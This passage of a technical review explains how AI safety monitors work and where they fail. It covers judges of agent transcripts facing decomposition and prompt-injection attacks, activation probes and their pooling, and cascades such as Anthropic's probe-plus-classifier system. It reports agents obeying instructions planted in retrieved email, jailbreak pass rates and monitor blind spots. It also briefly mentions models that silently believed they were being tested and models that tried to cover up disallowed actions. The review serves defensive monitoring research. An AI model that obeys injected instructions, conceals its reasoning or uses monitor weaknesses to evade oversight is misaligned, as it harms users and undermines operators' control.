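Latent reasoning scored highest at every model size, and its lead was larger than the 0.1 to 0.2 points by which its scores varied between random seeds. Written reasoning had no consistent advantage over labels alone, which fits Na's result. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the models trained on labels alone started as GuardReasoner models, which had already learned from written reasoning. Other training can bring similar gains. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which doesn't reason before it answers, scored 84.5 in loose mode on the same tests.

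### Judging what an agent does

Single prompts and replies give a language model little chance to use context. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts tests this ability better. It covers decomposition attacks, in which the user splits up a harmful goal, and prompt injection attacks, in which the agent retrieves something containing a malicious instruction, such as an email, and obeys the instruction as if it came from the user.

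The decomposition part has 582 harmful and 583 harmless transcripts, plus 582 harder ones that mix unrelated harmless requests into the attack. The injection part has 1,881 transcripts in which the agent follows the planted instruction, 947 in which it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task, and 1,644 that end in a refusal. The starting points came from earlier public datasets, but one Google model, Gemma 4, wrote the agents' replies and made up the tool outputs, so a monitor might do worse on real agents with real tools.

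Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations: 14 prompts for general-purpose models, Llama Guard 4 with two different category lists, and Qwen3Guard. In two of the prompts, they gave the judge the same conversation so far but asked it different questions. One question was how malicious the overall intention of the tasks was. The other was how malicious the agent's latest action was, with instructions to use everything else only as context. The table shows each monitor's highest recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. "In time" is the highest share first flagged between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, under the same cap. The decomposition columns leave out the harder transcripts.

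| Monitor | Decomposition: AUROC | Recall | In time | Injection: AUROC | Recall | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, judging overall intent | 0.961 | 98% | 15% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Gemma 4, judging the latest action | 0.953 | 95% | 46% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.913 | 83% | 42% | 0.803 | 49% | 29% |
| Llama Guard 4, benchmark's categories | 0.928 | 90% | 46% | 0.802 | 52% | 32% |
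| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.897 | 69% | 27% | 0.634 | 24% | 21% |

The judge of overall intent did little better than guessing on injection because every injection transcript, including the harmless ones, contains the planted instruction. It gave the top score to 63% of the transcripts in which the agent had ignored that instruction, so it has no operating point under the cap. This is partly due to how the benchmark defines harm, since an operator who wants to hear about every attempted injection would not count those flags as errors. But a monitor that decides whether to stop the agent should judge the agent's action, and asking about the action lowered AUROC on decomposition by less than 0.01. Qwen3.6 showed the same pattern, with its AUROC on injection rising from 0.685 to 0.992.

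Context helped with decomposition, as supporters of language-model judges would expect. Gemma 4's AUROC was 0.953 when it saw the whole conversation and 0.909 when it saw only the agent's latest message. Every other model that ran both versions also did worse with only the latest message. Asking for longer, step-by-step reasoning had less consistent effects. Across four pairs of prompts, it raised Gemma 4's AUROC on decomposition by 0.013 to 0.036 and lowered Qwen3.6's by 0.004 to 0.024.

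The guard models did reasonably well on decomposition but much worse on injection. Their categories describe kinds of content, such as violence, sexual material or self-harm. A bank transfer fits none of these, and it may be harmful only because the instruction came from a stranger's email instead of the user. Qwen3Guard's jailbreak category covers prompts that try to override the model's instructions, but not an agent's decision to obey such prompts. Replacing Llama Guard 4's categories with the benchmark's own list improved its results on decomposition but not on injection. Neither list had a category for obeying an instruction the user never gave, so the test doesn't show whether Llama Guard 4 could detect this if given such a category.

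Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the input format hurt the guard models' performance. Both models accept only alternating user and assistant turns, so tool outputs had to go into the user's turns. Giving each message its own turn lowered the AUROC on injection by 0.012 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.019 for Qwen3Guard, so the format doesn't explain their poor results.

### Early flags and flagged refusals

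On decomposition, even the best monitor raised its first flag at the right time on half of the harmful transcripts. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early, and none of the main monitors flagged late on more than 3% of harmful transcripts. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or searching for a target's credentials, which their labels deliberately exclude. Many operators would welcome a flag when the email is drafted, so the low scores partly reflect a strict definition.

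These figures are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold using the test transcripts. When they set the threshold beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, Gemma 4's timing scores on decomposition fell by about 12 percentage points on average, while recall hardly changed.

Monitors often flagged transcripts in which the agent refused to do harm. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful decomposition transcripts up to the agent's first harmful step and had the agent refuse to take it. The judges of the latest action still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models, although their thresholds allowed a false-positive rate of 10% on ordinary harmless traffic. These flags came from earlier messages, and the judges almost always rated the refusal itself as harmless. The guard models flagged 30% to 36% of the transcripts.

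Judges of overall intent flagged 82% to 99% of the refused transcripts on nine models, and most of these judges gave the refusal message itself an average score between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. A refusal usually includes a reason, such as that the tasks look like fraud, which supports a high score if the judge is asked about the user's intent. Whether these flags are false alarms depends on their purpose. They would help an operator find abusive accounts, but they prevent no harm, and they take up reviewers' time that the operator had set aside for attacks in progress.

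### Whether the rationale explains the verdict

A judge's written rationale may not be what produced its verdict, which would make it less useful as an audit trail. Na's experiments suggest that GuardReasoner's answer is largely determined before it generates its reasoning. Its training encourages this, because GPT-4o wrote the example rationales to justify correct labels it had been given. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its gpt-oss-safeguard models can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given.

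REALGUARD provides a more direct test, because it produces explanations separately from verdicts. When someone asks for an audit, a second small model receives the exchange and the guard's latent states and writes an explanation. A larger language model judged 87.7% of these explanations acceptable for the 8-billion-parameter guard, and people who checked a sample agreed with its judgments 95% of the time. But a version of the second model that received only the exchange still reached 83.8%. Most of what makes an explanation acceptable can therefore come from the text alone, regardless of what led the guard to its verdict. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link, and give an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong decision.

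Defenders of rationales can reply that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe what caused the verdict. A reviewer can check whether the cited passage is in the conversation and whether the cited rule is in the policy. OpenAI suggests that developers read the reasoning to understand the model's decisions and revise their policies repeatedly to improve results. A rationale based on a misreading of an exception, for instance, may show that the exception is badly worded. These checks can expose a bad verdict or policy, but passing them doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

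A monitor's design can also tie its verdict to evidence that a reviewer can see. One of Pramod and colleagues' monitors works in two steps. A first call to the language model copies out at least five passages that bear on how suspicious the agent is. A second call receives only those passages and the user's opening message, and rates them. This monitor had an AUROC of 0.953 on the full set of decomposition transcripts, including the harder ones, and 0.990 on injection. The judge of the latest action, which read the whole conversation, scored 0.952 and 0.985. A reviewer of the two-step monitor can read everything the second call received, but the monitor doesn't explain why the first call chose those passages.

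## The case for probes on the model's internal activations

A language model has to interpret a text before responding to it. If it answers "how do I kill a Python process" with a command for stopping a program, its activations must have reflected the harmless meaning of "kill". An encoder classifier or a prompted judge has to work out the meaning again from the raw text. A probe starts from the monitored model's activations, so it can be tiny. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe with 5,377 parameters, trained on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters.

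Supporters of probes claim that a probe can match a much larger outside monitor with almost no extra compute, and good evidence supports this for text similar to the probe's training data. They also claim that activations contain information missing from the text, such as an unstated influence on the model's answer. So far, the measured advantage from this extra information is small.

### From activations to a probability

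Let x be the list of activations for one token at one layer. A linear probe assumes that the logarithm of the odds of harm is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

log [P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x)] = w·x + b.

If we call the right-hand side the score s and solve for the probability, we get P(harmful | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, a score of 2 means 88% and a score of −2 means 12%.

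The assumption holds exactly when the activations of harmful and harmless texts form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread Σ but different centres, μ₁ and μ₀. The squared terms in the log-odds then cancel, leaving a linear formula with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The probe measures how far an activation lies along the direction that separates the two centres. Real activations are messier, but many researchers hold that language models represent high-level concepts roughly as single directions (the linear representation hypothesis). Oldfield and colleagues point to growing evidence of exceptions.

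Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss that LeanGuard uses. Each example with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and predicted probability p shifts w in proportion to (y − p)x. A harmful example that the probe rated at 10% therefore moves w a lot towards its activations, while one rated at 99% barely changes it. The watched model's weights stay fixed during training.

The developer also has to choose which layer to probe. Kramár and colleagues used one from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of Llama 3.3 70B on their training data and chose layer 31 of 80.

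### Why pooling matters

The formula gives a score s_j for each token j, but the operator needs one score for the whole text. Pooling is the step that combines them, and there are several ways to do it:

- **Mean:** average the scores over all n tokens, (1/n) Σ s_j.
- **Exponential moving average:** update a running score at each token, e_j = αs_j + (1 − α)e_(j−1), and keep the highest value it reaches. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each new token counts for half.
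- **Attention:** take a weighted average, Σ a_j s_j. A second set of learned weights, q, determines how much each token counts: a_j = exp(q·x_j) / Σ_k exp(q·x_k).
- **Maximum:** keep the single highest score.
- **Rolling-window attention:** slide a short window along the text, take the attention-weighted average inside each window, Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j, and keep the highest result.

The first of three example texts has ten tokens, and tokens 5 to 7 form a harmful phrase. Those three score +4 each and the other seven score −2 each. The second text adds 990 harmless tokens to the end of the first, also at −2 each. The third has ten harmless tokens, but the fifth is a misleading word that scores +3. For the two attention methods, we assume the probe has learned to give each token of the harmful phrase about seven times the weight of any other token, including the misleading word. The window is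 three tokens long, and the probe flags a text if its pooled score is above 0.

| Pooling | Harmful phrase in 10 tokens | Harmful phrase in 1,000 tokens | Misleading word in 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Exponential moving average | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Attention | 2.6 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Rolling-window attention | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.3 |

The mean misses the harmful phrase even in ten tokens, because the seven harmless scores outweigh it. Attention catches the phrase in the ten-token text but misses it in the long one, where 997 small weights add up to far more than three large ones. Harmless text doesn't dilute the maximum, but a single misleading word is enough to trigger it. This becomes more likely as texts get longer. If one harmless token in 10,000 gets a stray high score, a text of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at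 least one such token. The moving average reduces the effect of a stray score but doesn't remove it. The rolling window does best here because a misleading word has to outweigh its neighbours, and harmless text outside the window has no effect.

The rolling-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses windows of ten tokens. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, and it has ten sets of attention weights instead of one. They compared it with other designs on requests for help with cyberattacks, using the weighted error rate described earlier. An averaged linear probe had an error of 6.2%, an attention probe 3.5% and the rolling-window probe 2.6%. The attention probe did worst on very long prompts, where it missed 88% of attacks. Probes that took a plain maximum had errors from 2.5% to 38.1%, depending largely on how many harmless long prompts they flagged.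 The team also trained each design from 100 random starting points. In the typical run, the best design improved on the averaged linear probe by about 13 times as much as picking the best starting point typically improved a design.

McKenzie and colleagues found a different order when they used probes to detect conversations with serious consequences. Attention did best, closely followed by the plain mean and a variant of attention that weights tokens by their own scores. The maximum and the rolling mean did worse on most of the test sets. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often takes the whole conversation, while a maximum depends on the most alarming words. Their texts were also short, at most about 4,000 tokens, compared with an average of more than 900,000 for Kramár's long harmless prompts. The best pooling method therefore depends on how long the texts are and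 whether the harm is in one passage or spread throughout.

### Scoring a response during generation

A probe can produce a new score at every token, so it is well suited to stopping a response partway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe of this kind, built at the AI company Anthropic, that monitors the company's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training it is difficult because each example exchange has only one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score before the exchange is over.

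The probe is linear and takes the activations of every layer, joined into one long list. In training, the team replaced each token's score with the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−15)) / 16.

A single odd token can then trigger a flag only if its score is extreme. In use, the system applies an exponential moving average instead, because it then has to store only one number between tokens.

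The second change is to the loss. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless discussion of chemistry, after which one turns to weapons and the other stays harmless. An ordinary loss compares the score at every position with the label of the whole exchange. The shared opening then counts as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so training pushes its probability towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position by its own score:

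loss = Σ w_t × ℓ(y, z_t), where w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy at one position, and τ, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores.

For example, a harmful exchange might open with 100 harmless positions, correctly scored −5, followed by 20 harmful positions, correctly scored +5. A harmless exchange of the same length might score −5 everywhere except for a false alarm of +5 at one position.

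| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, every position scored correctly | 4.2 | 0.008 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | 0.05 | 5.0 |

With equal weights, training penalizes the probe heavily for correctly scoring the harmless opening as harmless, and barely penalizes it for the false alarm. The softmax weights reverse this. The opening receives only 0.02% of the total weight, so the probe can rate it harmless with almost no penalty. The false alarm receives over 99% of the weight in its exchange, which reflects its effect in use, where one flag cuts off the rest of the response. Weighting positions by the absolute value of the score would not work, because the confident harmless scores in the opening would again count heavily.

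Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, written by people whose attempts were not used for training. They set each monitor's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the smaller of two language models that the team had fine-tuned as monitors, and almost as well as the larger, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Smoothing and softmax weighting each lowered the success rate of attacks, and combining them lowered it most. Using fewer layers raised the success rate.

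The attacks were a fixed collection, so nobody was adapting them to the probe. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged the response at any point, even after the harmful part. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned monitors did. WildChat is a poor dataset for measuring these false positives if few of its users ask about chemistry or biology.

### Probes against outside monitors

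McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes if the text suggests that the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Many such interactions are legitimate, such as requests for medical advice, so a flag is a reason to review the interaction rather than block it. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples, in four languages and many styles. The team discarded examples that were ambiguous or that a simple word-counting classifier could easily label. They then tested the probes on six existing datasets that looked very different, including medical notes, tool use and deliberately provocative prompts.

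The attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC of 0.916. Probes on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.913 and 0.887, so the size of the monitored model made little difference. All three beat every outside monitor with 1 billion parameters, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model performed about as well as monitors with 8 to 12 billion. Prompted judges built on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B did better, but it is unclear by how much because the paper reports two averages for the Llama judge, 0.929 and 0.970. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe had a recall of 43% and the best language model 55%. Both figures are too low for a monitor used alone, and McKenzie and colleagues recommend the probe as a first filter that passes cases on for further checking.

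The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The team had kept two datasets entirely for the final test. On one, a set of provocative prompts, the probe beat every outside monitor except the Llama 70B judge. On the other, about mental health, it did worse than nearly all of them, and the team could not explain why. A classifier based only on word frequencies did far worse than the probe overall, so the probe was using more than vocabulary. Individual words could still mislead it. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the team removed "emergency".

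As few as 32 labelled examples from the test datasets' development portions clearly improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama 70B judge. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the outside monitors the same extra examples, so this shows that probes can adapt with little data, but not that they adapt better than the other monitors. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. Human checks broadly agreed with its labels, but the probe may have partly learned what GPT-4o labels "high-stakes".

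Oldfield and colleagues compared probes with outside monitors on harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset that includes WildGuardTest. Besides the linear probe, they tested a polynomial probe, which adds products of activations to the weighted sum:

s = b + Σ w_i x_i + Σ w_ij x_i x_j + …

The second sum lets the probe respond to pairs of activations that matter only in combination. Their version continues up to products of five activations. They trained it one order at a time, so an operator can stop after any order and still have a working probe. Both probes in the table used Gemma 3 27B.

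| Monitor | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial probe | 1.4 million | 88.5 |
| Linear probe | 5,377 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | not public | 86.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | not public | 83.2 |
| o3-mini, prompted | not public | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 76.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.6 billion | 69.9 |

The parameter counts make the comparison look too favourable to the probes because they leave out the 27-billion-parameter model that produces the activations. More importantly, the probes were trained on tens of thousands of WildGuardMix prompts, while the outside monitors had no extra training on this dataset. Oldfield and colleagues also had not tuned the instructions they gave the prompted judges. The result shows that a specialised probe can beat a general monitor on the kind of data the probe was trained on, as small encoders also did.

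The linear probe's F1 fell to 46.3 on ToxicChat, whose labels follow a different standard. It caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts but flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. Oldfield and colleagues attribute this mostly to the change in standard. One of their examples is a request for bikini wallpapers, which is acceptable under ToxicChat's standard but was flagged by their non-linear probes. The linear probe had learned one dataset's policy and, like an encoder with fixed labels, cannot be given a new policy through a written description.

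Across four watched models, the polynomial probe's extra terms raised F1 only slightly above the linear probe's, by between almost zero and 1.4 points when each probe used its best layer. A linear probe therefore captures most of what these probes can extract about harmful prompts, which supports the view that the watched model has already done the difficult processing needed to recognize them.

### Whether activations reveal more than the text

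None of these comparisons shows that the activations held anything the text did not, since a good enough reader could have found the harm in the words. The stronger claim for probes is that they can detect behaviour that a transcript doesn't show. For instance, if a user hints at a preferred answer and the model gives it, the transcript looks the same whether or not the hint changed the answer.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests a case like this. The team gave four models anecdotes from online forums and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, once with a hint about the desired answer and once without. The monitor had to determine from the run with the hint whether the model would have answered differently without it. The models answered in a single token, so there was no written reasoning to consult.

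The monitors were LoRA adapters, which are far more flexible than linear probes. They were switched on after the conversation ended and could use everything the model had stored while processing it. To confirm that the adapters could detect information found only in the activations, the team added a random vector to one model's activations or subtracted it from them. The adapters learned to tell which had been done, although this could not be inferred from any text.

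The team then trained separate monitors on altered versions of each run. One version added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, and left the text unchanged. In another, the whole conversation was in a single message, and in a third, the user's text was paraphrased. The model's activations on each version differed from those that had produced its answer, but the monitors still had to predict what happened in the original run. A simpler baseline used only the model's confidence in its original answer. The table gives the AUROC of each.

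| What the monitor used | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Confidence in the answer only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Access to the original run helped on every model, but by at most 0.014 over the best altered version. It also helped in a second task, in which a code submission contained a planted instruction for an agent to accept the submission.

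Monitors trained on the original run often had a larger advantage where the model's behaviour was unstable. For some anecdotes, a light paraphrase changed whether the hint made a difference. All the monitors did worse on these anecdotes, and the confidence baseline fell by as much as 0.275, but monitors trained on the original run had the highest average on all four models. The original activations should matter most in these cases, because the general meaning of the text is least useful for predicting what the model will do.

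In the experiment, the model's activations on a second reading of the transcript were nearly as informative as the originals. This doesn't compare activations with text, because the altered versions also supplied activations from the same model. Oldfield and colleagues cite research more relevant to the claim, 2026 work by Li and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues, in which methods that used activations had no consistent advantage over methods that used only text. They also cite evidence that some models explain their own activations better than an outside model can.

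The advantage of probes may grow as models write out less of their reasoning, even if it is small today. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a reason for Anthropic's increased work on monitoring activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

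### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. To catch a hidden motive, they would have to anticipate it and collect labelled examples. Researchers have therefore developed tools that describe activations in ordinary language, without requiring developers to specify in advance what to look for.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the watched model together. The first learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training needs no labels. It rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release,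 the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The training goal only requires a description to be useful for rebuilding the activation, not to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with other methods. Oldfield and colleagues note that tools of this general type can invent content. These tools also lose much of the probe's savings in compute, because a full-sized language model has to write each description.

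That drawback matters less when investigators are explaining a single incident than when a monitor runs on all traffic. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour, such as a model's attempts to cover up disallowed actions, often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

### One probe for one model

The main practical limits are that a probe needs access to the model's activations and is tied to a single model. Even a developer or host who has access needs serving software that can pass the activations to the probe. Each token has 5,376 activations per layer in Gemma 3 27B and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B, so a probe built for one doesn't fit the other. Two models with the same number of activations per layer may still represent harm along different directions. Cunningham and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but the version they tried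 on live traffic guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and needed that model's activations. Retraining takes little compute if the developer has kept the labelled exchanges, because the new model only has to process them once to supply new activations. The developer still has to choose the threshold again and repeat the tests for each new model, whereas a monitor that needs only text can stay in place.

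## The case for combining monitors

A probe takes almost no compute to run but follows one fixed policy, while a language model can apply a written policy but takes a lot of compute to run on every exchange. People who favour combining monitors argue that an operator can use both. In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute reads everything and passes only suspicious or uncertain cases to one that needs more. In an ensemble, the operator averages the scores of two monitors. Computer-vision researchers were using cascades by 2001, when Viola and Jones's object detector ruled out most of an image with quick tests and saved the slower tests for what remained.

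The best evidence comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In their tests, a probe backed by a language model did at least as well as the language model alone, at a small fraction of the cost. Other cascades have saved less or lost accuracy. In all of these cascades, outputs that the first monitor clears never reach the second.

### Clear, flag or defer

Kramár and colleagues define a cascade by two thresholds on the first monitor's score s:

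- if s ≤ t₁, clear the exchange;
- if t₁ < s < t₂, defer to the second monitor and accept its verdict;
- if s ≥ t₂, flag the exchange.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more traffic to the second monitor. Some cascades have no upper threshold, so the first monitor can clear or escalate an exchange but can't flag it alone. The second monitor then also has to check the blatant cases, but these are few if harm is rare, and checking them catches the first monitor's most confident false alarms.

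Kramár and colleagues choose the thresholds by starting with every exchange going to the language model, then moving exchanges to the probe in steps. Each step moves either the exchanges with the lowest probe scores, which the probe clears, or those with the highest, which it flags. They choose whichever adds less error per language-model call avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

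An operator whose budget falls between two of these policies could pick one at random for each exchange. Kramár and colleagues warn that this would help attackers, who could resubmit a prompt until they got the more lenient policy. The policy with the lowest error never requires this random choice.

### Escalating instead of refusing

A monitor that blocks users directly needs a very low false-positive rate, but the first stage of a cascade can have a higher one because its false alarms only trigger another check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a request to a manager instead of turning it down.

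Let r₁ and f₁ be the first stage's recall and false-positive rate, and let r₂ and f₂ be the second stage's, measured only on the exchanges it receives. In a cascade without an upper threshold,

recall = r₁ × r₂ and false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂.

In the service with a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a first stage with 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate escalates 99 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones. If the second stage flags 90% of those harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones, the cascade produces 89 correct flags and 500 false alarms, a precision of 15%. The second stage alone would produce about 10,000 false alarms, as in the earlier example.

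This example assumes that the second monitor's false-positive rate stays at 1% on the escalated exchanges, which is optimistic because those exchanges look harmful. In the worst case, the first monitor also wrongly flags all 10,000 exchanges that the second would wrongly flag, and the cascade removes no false alarms. The benefit therefore depends on how much the two monitors' errors overlap.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its stronger monitor alone, even without averaging the scores. They think this was because the two monitors' errors were largely unrelated. With a low enough threshold, the first stage screened out many of the second stage's potential false alarms but few of its correct flags.

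### What a cascade costs

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

total cost = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost.

They count only harmless traffic in the escalation rate, on the assumption that harmful traffic is too rare to affect the cost. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues, who built Constitutional Classifiers++, show how much the choice of first stage matters. In their first cascade, both stages were language models. The first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the total is

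0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 77% of this. Escalating less would save little, since the total can never fall below 0.33. In the later system, the first stage is a probe with almost no cost of its own, and it escalates about 5.5% of traffic:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055.

The 77% and the saving of about eightfold both match the figures that Cunningham and colleagues report, but two of their other figures don't fit. They write that the new second-stage model alone used a third as much compute as their earlier single classifier, and that the first cascade used 5.4 times less than that classifier. Those figures imply that the cascade used 0.56 times as much compute as its second stage alone, not 0.43.

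When a probe screens traffic first, nearly all the cost comes from escalation, so an operator who wants more caution can spend more to escalate more traffic. Lowering the threshold until 11% of traffic is escalated would double the cost to 0.11, still a quarter of the first cascade's.

### Why averaging two scores helps

An ensemble usually averages logits, the log-odds scores that a monitor computes before converting them to probabilities. Suppose each monitor's logit is the correct value plus an error, and the two errors have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

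σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

For example, if harmless exchanges have a correct logit of −4, the threshold is 0, and each monitor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, either monitor alone would flag 2.3% of these exchanges.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the averaged error | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.8% |
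| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.2% |

A second monitor adds little if it makes nearly the same mistakes as the first, but one that is no more accurate than the first still cuts false alarms tenfold if its mistakes are unrelated. The same reasoning applies to missed attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of monitors on their fixed collection of jailbreak attempts, using the probe and their two fine-tuned language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a smaller one. The probe and Haiku together let through the fewest attacks, clearly beating the pair of language models, which cost more to run. The probe's scores also correlated less with Haiku's than the smaller model's did, even though the team had trained all three on similar examples. The researchers conclude that the probe picks up signals that the language models miss.

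The correlation is indirect evidence for this because it compares scores, not errors, and two good monitors should both give higher scores to more blatant attempts. The team also chose each pair's weights using the test attacks, which inflates the ensembles' results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the pair of the probe and Haiku. McKenzie and colleagues found similar evidence with different models. Their probe performed better when combined with a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma, although Gemma was the weaker of the two.

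### Anthropic's production system

Constitutional Classifiers++ is both a cascade and an ensemble. A linear probe scores every exchange while the watched model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is generating its response. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7 and the system allows the exchange. If the probe gives +4 instead, the final score is +0.4 and the system refuses. A classifier score of −4 can therefore outweigh a mildly positive probe score but not a strongly positive one.

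Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores exchanges without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The probe had escalated 5.5% to the second stage, which therefore cleared about 99% of those. The table compares this system with its predecessors. The oldest used separate classifiers for prompts and responses, and the next used a single exchange classifier.

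| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% more compute if it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers of 2025. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the table, the team's own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that drop didn't come from the probe or the cascade. The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the two before it, but the rates come from different models and periods, so differences this small may be due to the traffic. The probe's clearest benefit is that it adds less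 compute, and the new system also did best when people tried to break it.

A cascade saves less compute when a more cautious operator escalates more exchanges to the classifier. On the fixed collection of attacks, a cascade led by the probe and escalating about 1% of exchanges stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. At the production system's escalation rate of 5.5%, the cascade uses about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything.

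### Google DeepMind's cascade

In tests on cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling-window probe with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much.

Deferring prompts at random could not have achieved this. Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would give an error of about 2.59%, between the two monitors' error rates. To beat Flash, the cascade has to defer the prompts that the probe tends to get wrong and leave the probe some that Flash would get wrong. Beyond a certain point, deferring more prompts to Flash raised the error again.

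The result is promising but uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap at most operating points, mainly because another batch of 100 training runs could have produced a better or worse probe. The team also swept the cascade's thresholds on the test data, which favours the cascade, but they consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter.

The size of the saving is also unclear. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that their best cascade defers 8% of prompts and in another that it defers about 3%. If deferred prompts were of average length, the cascade would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash at the first rate and a thirty-third as much at the second. The figure of one-fiftieth may refer to different thresholds, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average.

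Cascades ending in Flash did better than cascades ending in the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the team didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning.

### Where the gains were smaller

McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade that sent a language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and the model's scores. When a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B judged 40% of the conversations, the cascade did as well as that model judging all of them. The cascade came close to matching their strongest judge, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, while using less compute.

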